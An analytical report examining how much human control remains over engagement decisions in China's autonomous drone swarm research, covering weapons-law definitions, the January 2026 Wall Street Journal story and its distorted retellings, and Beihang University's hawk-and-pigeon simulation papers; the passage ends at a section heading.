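# Human control over lethal decisions in China's autonomous drone swarm programs

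## What human control over a drone swarm means

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, so that one person can direct the group without steering each drone. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are developing armed swarms, as are several other militaries. They want swarms largely because enough drones arriving together can overwhelm the defenses of a missile site or an aircraft carrier. But nobody can fly a hundred aircraft at once, so software has to do much of the work that pilots and gunners used to do. The hard question is whether that work includes deciding to attack a particular target, which is called the engagement decision.

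Lawyers and diplomats usually approach the question through the term "autonomous weapon system", meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) use nearly the same definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. Under the version in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a drone that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already picked, does not count. A swarm can therefore fly, search and keep formation without human help and still fall outside the category, because the definition depends on who or what selects the target and triggers the strike.

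### What makes a group of drones a swarm

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines a swarm as a set of robots that coordinate their actions to work together toward a goal. It lists five features: mass, diversity (the drones may carry different sensors or weapons), collaborative behavior, communication within the group, and decentralized autonomy. The number of drones alone is a poor test, because some experts would call two drones a swarm while others require at least 40.

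Light shows are the standard example of drones that look like a swarm from the ground but aren't one. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chip company Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation. An external computer commanded every drone, and none had any decision-making autonomy. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concede that an observer who doesn't know the algorithms will struggle to tell such a display from a swarm.

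Orders can travel through a swarm in several ways. One drone may assign tasks to all the others, which is simple but lets an enemy disrupt the whole swarm by shooting down that drone. Several "squad leaders" may each pass orders to their own group. The operator may also broadcast one order to the whole swarm and let the drones decide among themselves how to carry it out, sometimes through an auction in which each drone bids for tasks. Broadcasting makes the swarm hard to cripple, but it also makes individual drones' actions harder to predict, which matters a good deal when they carry explosives.

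In all of these designs, the operator controls the group rather than each drone. When the US Air Force tested its Perdix swarm, 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, planners first asked for a flight plan for each drone. None existed because the drones worked out their paths in the air. The planners had to learn to think in terms of a "box", an area and a period of time within which the swarm may operate.

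### One attack, step by step

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. A slightly different division suits swarms better. Suppose a commander sends thirty armed drones to destroy mobile missile launchers in a valley.

To have a swarm search a valley, a person first marks out the area, sets a time limit and says what to look for. The software divides the area among the drones and, when one crashes, sends others to cover the gap. During the search, a sensor may detect something of interest, such as a large warm object under trees. An operator could in principle watch the video from every drone, but could hardly follow thirty at once, so the software will probably flag such objects.

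To identify an object, the software compares it with a target profile, a stored description of a type of target by its shape, heat, radar signature or speed. A person may then look at the image and confirm that it shows a launcher. Alternatively, the commander may have accepted before takeoff that anything matching the profile counts as a launcher, in which case the drones could mistake a fuel truck with a similar shape for one and attack it.

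Next, the swarm decides which drone goes after which target. This step, called target assignment, is easy to confuse with the engagement decision. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a person chooses the target and authorizes the swarm to engage it, and the swarm then picks the attacking drone by distance and payload. In that case, the person has made the engagement decision. But the same algorithm can also assign drones to targets that no person has seen. If the drones then strike without a person's approval, the software has made the engagement decision.

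For the engagement decision, an operator may approve each launcher separately, approve a batch, or have a few seconds to object before the drones attack. The drones may also attack a launcher because it matches the profile, without an operator's approval. During the strike, a person may still be able to call the drone off if the radio connection works. Link loss, the loss of radio contact between a swarm and its operator or among its drones, often through jamming, removes that possibility.

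The last step is damage assessment. If the software concludes that a launcher has survived and sends another drone, it has started a second attack. Lundgren and Wood argue that full autonomy raises concerns in engagement and assessment that it does not raise in the earlier steps. They also consider it much less problematic for a machine to track a target that a human has identified than for a machine to find a target and hand it to a human to track.

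### In, on and outside the loop

Weapons are usually classified by the role a person plays in controlling them. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, set out the three categories that most later writers use, and the PLA has its own version.

A weapon with a *human in the loop* attacks only after a person approves or directs the attack. Britain's remotely piloted Reaper aircraft, for example, released weapons over Afghanistan only on a command from their flight crews.

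With a *human on the loop*, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The common example is close-in defense guns on warships, which fire at incoming missiles automatically because a human would be too slow. A supervisor can cancel or suspend the firing.

With a *human outside the loop*, no person is able, or expected, to intervene while the weapon carries out its task. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which AI identified the targets and ten drones killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

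The categories are useful, but their boundaries are blurry. Human Rights Watch warned from the start that supervision "on the loop" can be so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. A supervisor who has thirty video feeds to watch and two seconds to act is an obvious example. Human Rights Watch (2013) also noted that the US directive on autonomy in weapons counts human-supervised weapons as autonomous.

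One swarm can also move between categories during a single flight, without any change in hardware. A swarm that waits for approval has a human in the loop only while the radio works. If the enemy jams the radio, the drones will turn back, circle, or attack whatever matches the target profile, depending on what their designers chose in advance. A 2011 British doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor for approval, and described letting it fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step".

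### Deciding early and deciding late

One commander looks at a picture of a missile launcher and approves the strike on it. Another chooses a valley, a one-hour period and the category "missile launchers", then launches the swarm and takes no further part. A human decided to attack in both cases, but the second commander decided earlier and without knowing which specific objects the swarm would strike.

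According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know, after activating it, which specific target it will strike, or exactly when and where. Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives an example from July 2026, in which Russian operators "selected a target category, not a victim" when they programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a gas station in Ukraine. The drone flew with no link to any operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three.

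Some lawyers argue that whoever launches an autonomous weapon stays responsible for what it does, so the decision to launch is sufficient human control. That position is reasonable when the weapon is limited to a small area and a short time, such as ten minutes over empty sea, because little is likely to change. It gets weaker as the area and time grow, since people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change.

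Even when approval comes late, an operator can technically approve every strike without judging any of them, by pressing a button whenever the screen lights up. So a claim of "human control" means little unless the reader knows which decision the human made and what they knew at the time.

### What the rules of war require

A swarm attack must follow the same rules as any other attack under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan an attack to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

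These duties fall on people. A drone whose program reacts to the heat pattern of an armored vehicle is not applying the law. The ICRC therefore concludes that a commander, who cannot know which strike an autonomous weapon will carry out, must judge beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. It considers this feasible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. A commander who sends thirty drones to look for launchers in a valley with a road and a village would have to judge many possible strikes.

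The difficulty of the task depends heavily on whether the weapon attacks machines or people. A missile heading for a ship has a distinctive speed and radar signature, carries no people, and has no civilian use. Tanks, military radars and warships are also military by their nature. Other objects are military only temporarily. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying passengers, and looks the same in both uses.

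It is even harder to judge whether a person is a lawful target, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains legal protection at that moment, perhaps seconds before a strike. A stored profile of "enemy soldier" may well miss the change. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a ban on weapons that target people directly.

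Most autonomous weapons in service today attack objects, usually where civilians are absent and under real-time supervision. Mines are the major exception. Weapons aimed at objects can still kill people, since a tank has a crew and a missile shot down over a town falls on the town. Software that coordinates drones against other drones could also coordinate them against infantry, which would raise a very different legal problem. Governments disagree about which autonomous weapons are unacceptable, and China's definition is notably narrow.

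### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law. In 2013 the UK government told parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that this promised very little, because even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human somewhere setting its mission parameters, which the group considered clearly insufficient on its own. The group asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, which would require operators to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person to take a positive action to start the attack, and people to answer for the outcome.

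Article 36 (2016) developed the idea in a paper for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. The paper starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not in control either. From there it derives four elements:

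- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the goal, the weapon and the place
- timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene in time
- accountability, including for those who build and maintain the system

In plainer words, the people in charge need understanding, time, the ability to stop the attack, and responsibility for it.

The term "attack" is hard to apply to swarms. Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but fears that autonomy will stretch the term until an entire operation counts as a single attack, covered by a single human judgment. The group says a machine must not proceed from one attack to the next without fresh human judgment, but it gives no number of drones, minutes or square kilometers at which one attack becomes two. Thirty drones operating over a valley for an hour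 could therefore count as one attack or thirty.

The main objection to the phrase "meaningful human control" is that it is too vague to apply. UNIDIR noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so control might mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. A government could honestly promise control over the system without offering control over each attack. Article 36 replies that every rival adjective ("appropriate", "effective", "sufficient") leaves the same gap, and that "meaningful" marks a threshold states have yet to define. The wording under negotiation in Geneva in early 2026, which ThePrint reported as "context appropriate human judgment and control", somewhat supports this. The reply is a fair defense of the word, but it does not supply a test, and Article 36 admits that its elements of meaningful human control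 give no immediate answer about how much control is enough.

More recently, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) has argued that control is the wrong thing to ask for. It takes control to mean direct oversight of a system's actions and the power to intervene in them, finds that this is in tension with the benefits of autonomy, and proposes "meaningful human command" instead. This objection applies only if control means supervising each machine. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on swarms in disaster response, holds that control does not require people to direct every drone's movement, but that they and their institutions must control the mission's purpose and boundaries, morally important classifications, escalation, intervention where feasible, and later review.

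That reading of human control suits a swarm better. It emphasizes details that an outsider can at least ask about: how large the box was, whether a person checked that the object under the trees was a launcher, how many seconds that person had to refuse, and what the drones would have done if they had lost radio contact.

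## The January 2026 report, its coverage and the responses

In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Josh Chin about Chinese military-linked engineers who train drone swarms and ground robots on animal behavior. *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), a notice by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the online headline and the date, January 24. The article ran on the front page of the print edition on January 26 as "China Plots AI-Driven Military", and the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, lists it under that date. Other outlets soon retold the story, and several made stronger claims than Chin did about how advanced the weapons were and how little control people would have over them.

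### What Chin reported

Chin relied on patent filings, government tenders and university research papers, according to *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*, a retelling on the technology news site BGR. Chin also used Chinese military writings, state television and interviews with outside analysts.

The main example comes from Beihang University in Beijing, one of seven universities with strong links to China's military. Engineers led by Professor Duan Haibin studied how hawks select their prey, then trained defending drones to identify and destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft. They trained the attacking drones to evade the defenders as doves would. In a five-against-five simulation, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the work in April 2024, one of hundreds that Chinese defense companies and universities have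 obtained for swarm technology in recent years.

Other Chinese researchers have drawn on the behavior of ants, sheep, coyotes and whales. *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, a long summary on the Latvian news site Inbox.lv, describes the results as theoretical improvements in cooperation between unmanned machines. The coyotes in the Journal's headline therefore refer to a family of coordination algorithms, which give many drones rules for acting and reacting together.

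"Robot wolves" also appear in the article, but "wolf" is the product's name, and Inbox.lv's summary mentions no study of how wolves behave. They are armed robot dogs that China showed at a military parade in September 2025. Their maker, the state-owned China South Industries Group, told state media that it was working on ways to combine packs of them with swarms in the air.

The sentence most relevant to human control describes what the PLA hopes to build. Chin wrote that the PLA was "intensely focused" on using AI to deploy swarms of drones, robot dogs and other autonomous systems that "could overwhelm enemies or erect impenetrable defenses with minimal human input". *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026), a Brane Space blog post, quotes the sentence from the print edition.

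Chin connected this aim to Chinese military thinking. In October 2024, a group of Chinese military theorists predicted a new style of warfare based on algorithms, with unmanned systems as the main force and swarm operations as the main way of fighting. They compared AI to gunpowder, which China invented but, in the view of many Chinese, other countries used more effectively as a weapon. Chin also interviewed Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In the foundation's notice, *China Studies Fellow Sunny Cheung Interview for Wall Street Journal* (Cheung, 2026), he sees a growing consensus in Chinese military writings that autonomous systems "have the potential to perform ..." in concrete tactical missions.

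The tenders, in which the PLA asks companies to supply something, came from a collection that CSET had assembled. One odd request was for AI-made deepfake videos that lasers would project onto buildings, and another was for a ground vehicle that would rupture its targets' eardrums with loud noise. Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher, told Chin that the PLA wanted to see whether any company could deliver such a thing so that the PLA could produce it at scale.

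Chin wrote that militaries around the world were interested in self-teaching AI of the kind behind ChatGPT, but that its military use was "still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy". According to Brane Space's summary of the article, current swarms depend almost entirely on radio communication between the drones, which electronic attacks easily disrupt. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told Chin that the main challenge was getting the animal-based algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat.

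### What "minimal human input" covers

A swarm needs very little human input when a commander approves every target and the software only assigns those targets to drones. It needs even less when no one approves targets and it attacks whatever matches a stored profile. Chin's phrase fits both cases because it describes how much work people do, but not which tasks they keep.

Having few people per drone is also not new or particular to China. As early as 2015, one pilot controlled 50 drones in tests at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, according to *How China's Drones Are Learning from Hawks to Transform Modern Warfare*, a retelling on the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. A better argument for reading the phrase strongly is that a force that wants hundreds of drones to arrive together will have too few operators to judge each target, and will probably want either batch approval or no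 approval at all. This is a sensible guess about incentives, but still a guess, and batch approval is very different from no approval.

Among Chin's sources, a patent shows that engineers worked out a method and thought it worth protecting. A tender shows that somebody in the PLA wanted to buy something, and the theorists' article shows what some people close to the military expect of future war. Chin inferred from these sources a general move toward swarms that fight with little human help. The inference is a good one, since documents from engineers, buyers and theorists all support it and Cheung reads the military literature similarly. But none of these documents is an order, a manual or a rule about when an operator must approve a strike. Cheung's remark doesn't show when approval is required either, because commanders may still require a person to authorize an attack even if a machine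 can fly, search or intercept better than a person.

The hawk project comes closest to the engagement decision, since its software picks the target. But every aircraft on the other side in the simulation was an enemy, so the hawks chose only among targets their designers had already designated. That is closer to target assignment than to deciding whether something may be attacked. The enemy aircraft were also uncrewed. Selecting the most vulnerable target would be troubling in other settings. Among infantry, for example, it would tend to favor the slow, the isolated and the injured, some of whom the law protects.

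Any swarm outside a simulation must also recognize what it sees. Duan told a drone conference in Beijing in July 2025 that Chinese researchers were trying to imitate the eyes of eagles and fruit flies to solve problems with drones' perception. If the leader of the hawk project still saw perception as a problem, software identification was probably a weakness at that time, and a swarm that attacked targets it had identified itself would have been risky for its owners as well as for civilians.

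Jamming can make a swarm lose coordination and may leave it unable to complete an attack without its operator. This weakness, which Chin reported, gives engineers a reason to move decisions from the operator to the drones, including the engagement decision if the PLA allows it. The reported secrecy is a reason to distrust claims that China has fielded such weapons, but also a reason not to treat the lack of public evidence as proof that it hasn't.

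### How the story changed as it spread

Ground News, a site that groups coverage of the same event, counted seven articles on its page *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons with Learning from Hawks, Coyotes*. Some outlets did not work directly from the Journal. For instance, 112.ua credits its version to another Ukrainian outlet, TSN.ua.

The simulation sounded more like a physical event with each retelling. BGR called it a "test" in which hawk-trained drones "neutralized" their dove counterparts, and left out that the fight took place in software. 112.ua called it an "experiment" and a "stark demonstration". Both 112.ua and Inbox.lv also turned the doves into pigeons, probably because Russian and Ukrainian use one word for both. 112.ua wrote that hawks eliminated all the pigeons in 5.3 seconds, which readers could take to mean real birds. Brane Space wrote that the Chinese were "using actual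 hawks". That blog is more reliable where it quotes Chin than where it paraphrases. It also gives the noise weapon a volume of 400 decibels, far above the roughly 194 at which a sound wave in air becomes a shock wave.

Savvy Monk's newsletter *China Is Training Drones to Hunt Like Predators* (2026) begins with the moment in an arms race when technology "stops feeling theoretical". Inbox.lv's summary, however, uses the word "theoretical" to describe what the animal-based algorithms had achieved.

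The coverage also turned "wolf", a brand name for an armed robot dog, into a research finding. BGR wrote that Chinese researchers had built the behavior of hawks, wolves and coyotes into their AI systems. *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* (Curry, 2026), published on the business technology site eWeek, reported that researchers at a military-linked university had studied all three animals, and that wolf-pack hunting tactics had inspired teams of robots that fan out to intercept targets. Curry also omitted the doves and gave their role in Inbox.lv's account, evading dangerous enemies, to the coyotes. The change to the wolves matters for human control because robots that hunt like a wolf pack sound as if they need nobody's permission to attack, whereas a renamed armed robot dog could be under any degree of human control.

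The coverage often presented plans as finished work. Duan said researchers were trying to imitate eagles' eyes, but BGR reported that they had trained AI systems to do it. China South Industries was still working out how to join its robot wolves to aerial swarms when DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, described the combination as "Airborne hawks. Ground wolves. Networked intelligence binding them together." Curry wrote that researchers were working on AI systems for propaganda and deepfakes, whereas Bresnick said the PLA was asking whether anyone could supply them.

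Two outlets also misreported the patent count. Chin counted at least 930 Chinese patent filings on swarm intelligence since 2022 and about 60 in the United States, at least 10 of which came from Chinese organizations. Ground News called the filings "patents", although a filing is only an application, and BGR credited all the US filings to US engineers.

Some retellings also combined largely unrelated programs. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), an Indian news report from the day before Chin's article, covered Chinese state television footage of a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier was said to control more than 200 drones. BGR placed that test beside Beihang's hawk patent and wrote that observers were wondering whether Chinese swarm technology was moving beyond its infancy. Beihang's patented work was a simulation and a different university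 ran the test, so the two together are not evidence of a hawk-trained swarm of 200 drones.

Curry made a similar connection in the eWeek piece, which describes systems called Swarm I and Swarm II launching hundreds of drones that then switch between hunting the vulnerable and hiding from the strong. Swarm-2 exists, and according to Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, it is the ground combat vehicle of a drone system called Atlas. Vehicles of that kind carry and launch drones. Neither Brane Space nor Inbox.lv connects any launcher to the animal research.

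Curry also wrote, without giving a source, that these swarms can "continue operating autonomously even when communications are jammed". This is close to the opposite of the weakness that Brane Space found in Chin's article. Some Chinese swarm may well be able to keep flying through jamming, but "continue operating" doesn't specify whether its drones would turn back or attack once they lost contact with their operator.

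The biggest jump comes in OECD's *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior*. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects news of harm from AI, and an AI system wrote the entry's summary. The wording on people and on the state of the weapons had already drifted by then:

| Version | What is left to people | State of the weapons |
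|---|---|---|
| Chin, as quoted by Brane Space | "minimal human input" | what they "could" do |
| Inbox.lv | "minimal human involvement" | what they "will be able to" do |
| Curry | "minimal human input" | in development, "with the capability to deploy and operate" |
| OECD | "minimal human oversight" | "being actively tested and deployed" |

A weapon can fire with hardly any human input and still be under human oversight, as a warship's close-in defense guns are when a supervisor watches them. Minimal oversight would mean that nobody is really watching, or that whoever is watching can do little. Chin's sentence does not support that claim, and there is even less support for the word "deployed."

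The monitor also classified the story as an incident, its category for harm that has happened, rather than as a hazard. According to its explanation, some of the systems are still in development or procurement, but China has demonstrated some AI-enabled weapons and is pursuing them for the battlefield, which implies "realized or imminent harm" and therefore makes the story an incident. That conclusion does not follow from the pursuit of a weapon, because Chin reported no attack by such a swarm and no victims. The entry nevertheless lists death and injury as types of harm. A disclaimer says the information should not be taken as the official view of the OECD or its members, but automated counts of the database's incidents will include this one.

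Some of the coverage repeated the report's cautions. Inbox.lv included Bradley's remark about real drones, and Brane Space included Chin's comments on infancy, secrecy and jamming. BGR ended with its own caveat, that the role of predator-based models in a future AI arms race "remains a matter of speculation". Curry's piece and the OECD's summary have no such warning.

### Who responded

Bresnick, Cheung and Bradley spoke to Chin before publication, so their remarks are part of the article's evidence, not reactions to it. Each discussed a limited point: what the PLA wants to buy, what its theorists write, and how hard the engineering is. None of them claimed that a Chinese swarm now attacks without human approval. CSET and the Jamestown Foundation later posted short notices of the interviews but added no argument. CSET has a similar notice for another Journal article in which Bresnick appears,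 about the PLA's use of private companies and civilian universities, so quotations from the two articles are easily confused.

Among those who responded directly, the blogger at Brane Space was the most worried, concluding that the United States should take the Chinese effort "very seriously indeed", mainly because China could combine AI with factories able to produce a million or more drones a year. 112.ua makes the same comparison and puts American production in the tens of thousands. The concern about numbers is reasonable, but larger numbers affect who decides to kill only indirectly, by leaving less human attention for each drone.

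No public response to the article from a US, Taiwanese or Chinese official has come to light.

According to Brane Space, the article ends by describing what the Pentagon was doing to close the gap with China, including a new long-range kamikaze drone that costs $35,000. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, reports that the Pentagon's drone initiative had ordered 22,320 systems and that suppliers had delivered fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. Ukraine, by comparison, built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. These production figures don't show whether people choose the targets, since a kamikaze drone can either fly to a target that a person chose in advance or look for one by itself.

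The RUSI commentary also suggests a demographic motive, separate from speed and jamming. China's population will shrink by 250 million by 2050 and its workforce by at least a quarter, so Beijing may come to need machines that can fight. A shortage of soldiers would push the PLA toward fewer operators per drone. It would not by itself require the PLA to give up human approval of attacks, since one officer can approve many strikes, though with little scrutiny of each.

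Officials and analysts made general statements about Chinese drones around the same time, and a reader could mistake some of them for responses to Chin. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, an article in a Columbia University journal, recounts Taiwan's January 17 report that a single Chinese reconnaissance drone had spent several minutes in Taiwanese airspace over the Pratas Islands. Taiwan made that report a week before the Journal's article appeared, so it was not a response. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington (ISW, 2026) reviewed earlier flights near Taiwan's outlying islands and could not establish whether some of the drones in 2022 were military or civilian. Observers who cannot tell whether a drone is military certainly cannot determine its rules for attacking.

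In late February the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026). In it, Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell propose that Taiwan meet an invasion with masses of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles, alongside artillery, mines and air defenses, to destroy large numbers of PLA forces before they can win control of the air and sea. The proposal addresses a Chinese invasion in general, but it is also a reminder that both sides of the strait face pressure to use drones in numbers too large to supervise closely.

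American warnings continued through the year. In November, International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026) reported US warnings about Chinese fighter pilots training with simulated unmanned wingmen. A wingman drone accompanies a crewed aircraft, so a nearby pilot could approve its attacks. It is therefore a poor guide to what a swarm launched from a truck would do.

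The PLA was already publicizing its drones before the article appeared. Asia Society (2026) noted in early February that the PLA had released material on both drone and counter-drone training in recent weeks, starting with state television footage of a navy unit on January 4. In a September statement reported by Liang, a research institute of CETC, a state-owned electronics company, described China as accelerating its move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment and large-scale use. CETC has swarms to sell and so has reason to sound optimistic, yet its institute presented deployment as still under way more than seven months after the OECD's summary had treated it as a fact. The institute also warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It listed planning and decision-making among the abilities a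 swarm needs, a label broad enough to include choosing whom to attack as well as choosing a route.

In a June Euronews report, *'AI is the key to global power status'*, Desmarais (2026) found that the true extent of China's military AI was still unclear to outside experts, despite public displays of autonomous drones, AI-powered naval weapons and robot dogs.

The most explicit statement about human control in the wider coverage is in CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice of a different article, published in the Asian affairs magazine The Diplomat. That article covers PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous swarms for urban warfare, particularly in a conflict over Taiwan. According to the notice, the PLA is pursuing "intelligentization", its term for war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons, in order to hand battlefield decisions to AI and so enable strikes with minimal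 human oversight. This goes further than Chin's sentence by referring to both strikes and oversight. It also concerns cities, where civilians are everywhere and a target profile is most likely to be wrong. But the notice describes what the PLA is seeking, on the basis of research, and an army can fund research into a weapon for years without deciding how much autonomy to give it.

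## What the published papers and patents show

Duan Haibin's group at Beihang University has for several years published papers and patents that apply the behavior of hawks and pigeons to drones, and the contest reported in the *Wall Street Journal* is one of many results. Engineers write such documents to show that a new method beats older ones. They rarely discuss who would authorize an attack, but they do describe which decisions the software makes, often in more detail than press reports or parades provide.

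### Hawks that defend and pigeons that attack

The casting looks backward at first, because the hawks defend and the pigeons attack. Hawks supply a model for chasing and catching. Pigeons supply a model for a group that wants to reach a fixed place together, as a flock does when it flies home. (Chinese has one word for doves and pigeons, and the group's English-language papers use "pigeon".)

The two sides play a game in the mathematical sense, in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. If every defender chases the nearest attacker, for instance, the enemy can send one drone ahead as bait. The software therefore looks for tactics that still work against the other side's best reply.

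The group had this idea by 2021. Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method*, a patent from that year that lists Duan as first inventor, addresses how a large swarm should choose its tactics during a fight. In the worked example, 50 blue drones search for a red base and try to strike it, while 50 red drones try to stop them. The software tabulates what each side would gain from every pairing of tactics, then works out a mix of tactics for each side. The inventors ran the example in MATLAB, a standard engineering program, on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The patent's summary does not compare the method with any other.

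*Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making* (He, Huo and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, inspired by a species of hawk that hunts in groups, for deciding which aircraft in two opposing teams of combat drones should attack and which should defend. The software assigns these roles using a score of the tactical situation.

*Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (Ruan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses how defenders can protect a target from a swarm, which is closer to the problem the Journal described. Ruan's team modeled aircraft flight fairly realistically and used interception time to map the zone from which the defenders win. Each drone makes its own decisions, which is meant to let the method work for large swarms. They report a better win rate, more captures and better times than leading methods for the same kind of game.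 The abstract gives neither the margins nor the number of drones.

In a fight among many aircraft, something must also determine which aircraft pursues which. *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method imitating the pursuit evasion behavior* (Tong, Duan and Wei, May 2024) is almost entirely about this problem of target assignment. The software divides a three-dimensional battle into groups and assigns the tasks within it. Tong, Duan and Wei also prove that the game has a stable solution, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and they compare the method with others in simulation.

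In *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method of UAV Swarm for Attack-Defense Confrontation*, another Beihang team, Chi, Wei and colleagues (2023), call the demand for swarms that can attack and defend "urgent". They borrowed from group hunting in nature because the training time of existing learning methods grows exponentially with the size of the swarm.

In this work, the software chooses tactics, roles, pursuers and flight paths. None of the descriptions includes a step in which a person approves an attack. They also omit the earlier step of deciding whether an aircraft is hostile.

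### Five kills in 5.3 seconds

The five-against-five contest comes from a patent the engineers obtained in April 2024. A separate patent from 2021 also sets hawks against doves, but with 50 drones on each side and a base to protect.

All the evidence suggests that the 5.3-second fight was simulated. According to Inbox.lv's summary, the Journal presented the animal research as a way to model clashes between swarms. The retellings quote nothing from the patent that suggests a flight test, and they mention no airfield or wrecked aircraft. The 2021 patent and the May 2024 paper both relied on simulation. The fight's length also suggests a simulation, because a small drone flying at 20 meters per second covers only about 106 meters in 5.3 seconds. Unless the aircraft were much faster, the two teams in a real fight would have had to start very close together.

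Five kills in 5.3 seconds is about one per second. No operator could judge five aircraft one by one at that pace, so if a swarm actually fought this way, an operator would have to approve the targets as a group, or the swarm would have to attack without human approval.

The simulation starts when the fight starts, though, so the 5.3-second figure leaves out the earlier period in which a person would normally decide. Suppose a base's radar picks up five drones two kilometers away, approaching at 20 meters per second, which gives the base 100 seconds before they arrive. An officer could spend most of that time confirming that they are hostile and then approve the interception of all five, and the hawks could still finish in 5.3 seconds.

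The hawks' targets are uncrewed, so a mistaken kill at that speed would destroy a machine and perhaps whatever the wreckage landed on. The closest thing to a human target in the hawk and pigeon work is the red base in the 2021 patent, since a real base would have people in it. In the patent's example, the base is only a target that one side attacks and the other defends.

### From assigning a target to attacking it

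A later Beihang paper goes further toward the engagement decision and describes the whole sequence. In *Swarm Maneuver Decision Method Based on Learning-Aided Evolutionary Pigeon-Inspired Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked how a swarm can choose good maneuvers in air combat when there are far too many possible moves to search. One author works at an aircraft design institute in Shenyang that belongs to AVIC, China's state-owned aircraft maker. This suggests industry interest, but not that anyone has adopted the method.

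Sensors first locate the swarm's own drones and the enemy's. The software then allocates targets and calculates how much force each one requires. The attack mission starts "when the attack conditions are met." If the target survives, the swarm requests reinforcements. If the mission is unfinished, the software allocates targets again and the cycle repeats.

The software in this design assigns targets, starts the attack, assesses the damage and decides whether to attack again. The paper describes no human role in this cycle. It comes closest when it says drones can carry out coordinated actions "autonomously or semi-autonomously", but it does not explain what a person would do in semi-autonomous operation.

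Sun and colleagues tested target allocation with 6, 10 and 15 red drones against 10 blue ones, and reported that the software quickly found a good allocation in all three cases. They also ran smaller fights, including one drone against two and two against two. In some of these, a red drone won by luring its opponent into an obstacle.

The headline result is an average win rate 36.7 percent higher than that of similar algorithms. This figure appears to come from 100 simulated one-on-one drone fights in which the two sides started on equal terms. The comparison covered four other search algorithms, including the standard pigeon-inspired one. The result is a slightly odd one to lead with in a paper about swarms, since a duel involves no target assignment.

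The simulator also leaves out some of the difficulties of real combat. It counts a drone as shot down once it has stayed within the enemy's attack range for a certain time, so there are no misfires or near misses. Every drone in a formation shares everything that the swarm's sensors detect. Sun's team acknowledges that incomplete information is normal on a real battlefield, where jamming and interference are common, and calls this "undoubtedly fatal" for swarm algorithms that depend on awareness of their surroundings. They say they added a learning component to make the method more robust, but that their simulations cannot represent performance in real combat.

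The paper includes a statement on dual-use research, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends. In it, the researchers call for responsible deployment and attention to ethics and regulation, but they do not specify a role for a human operator.

### Fighting with weak radio links

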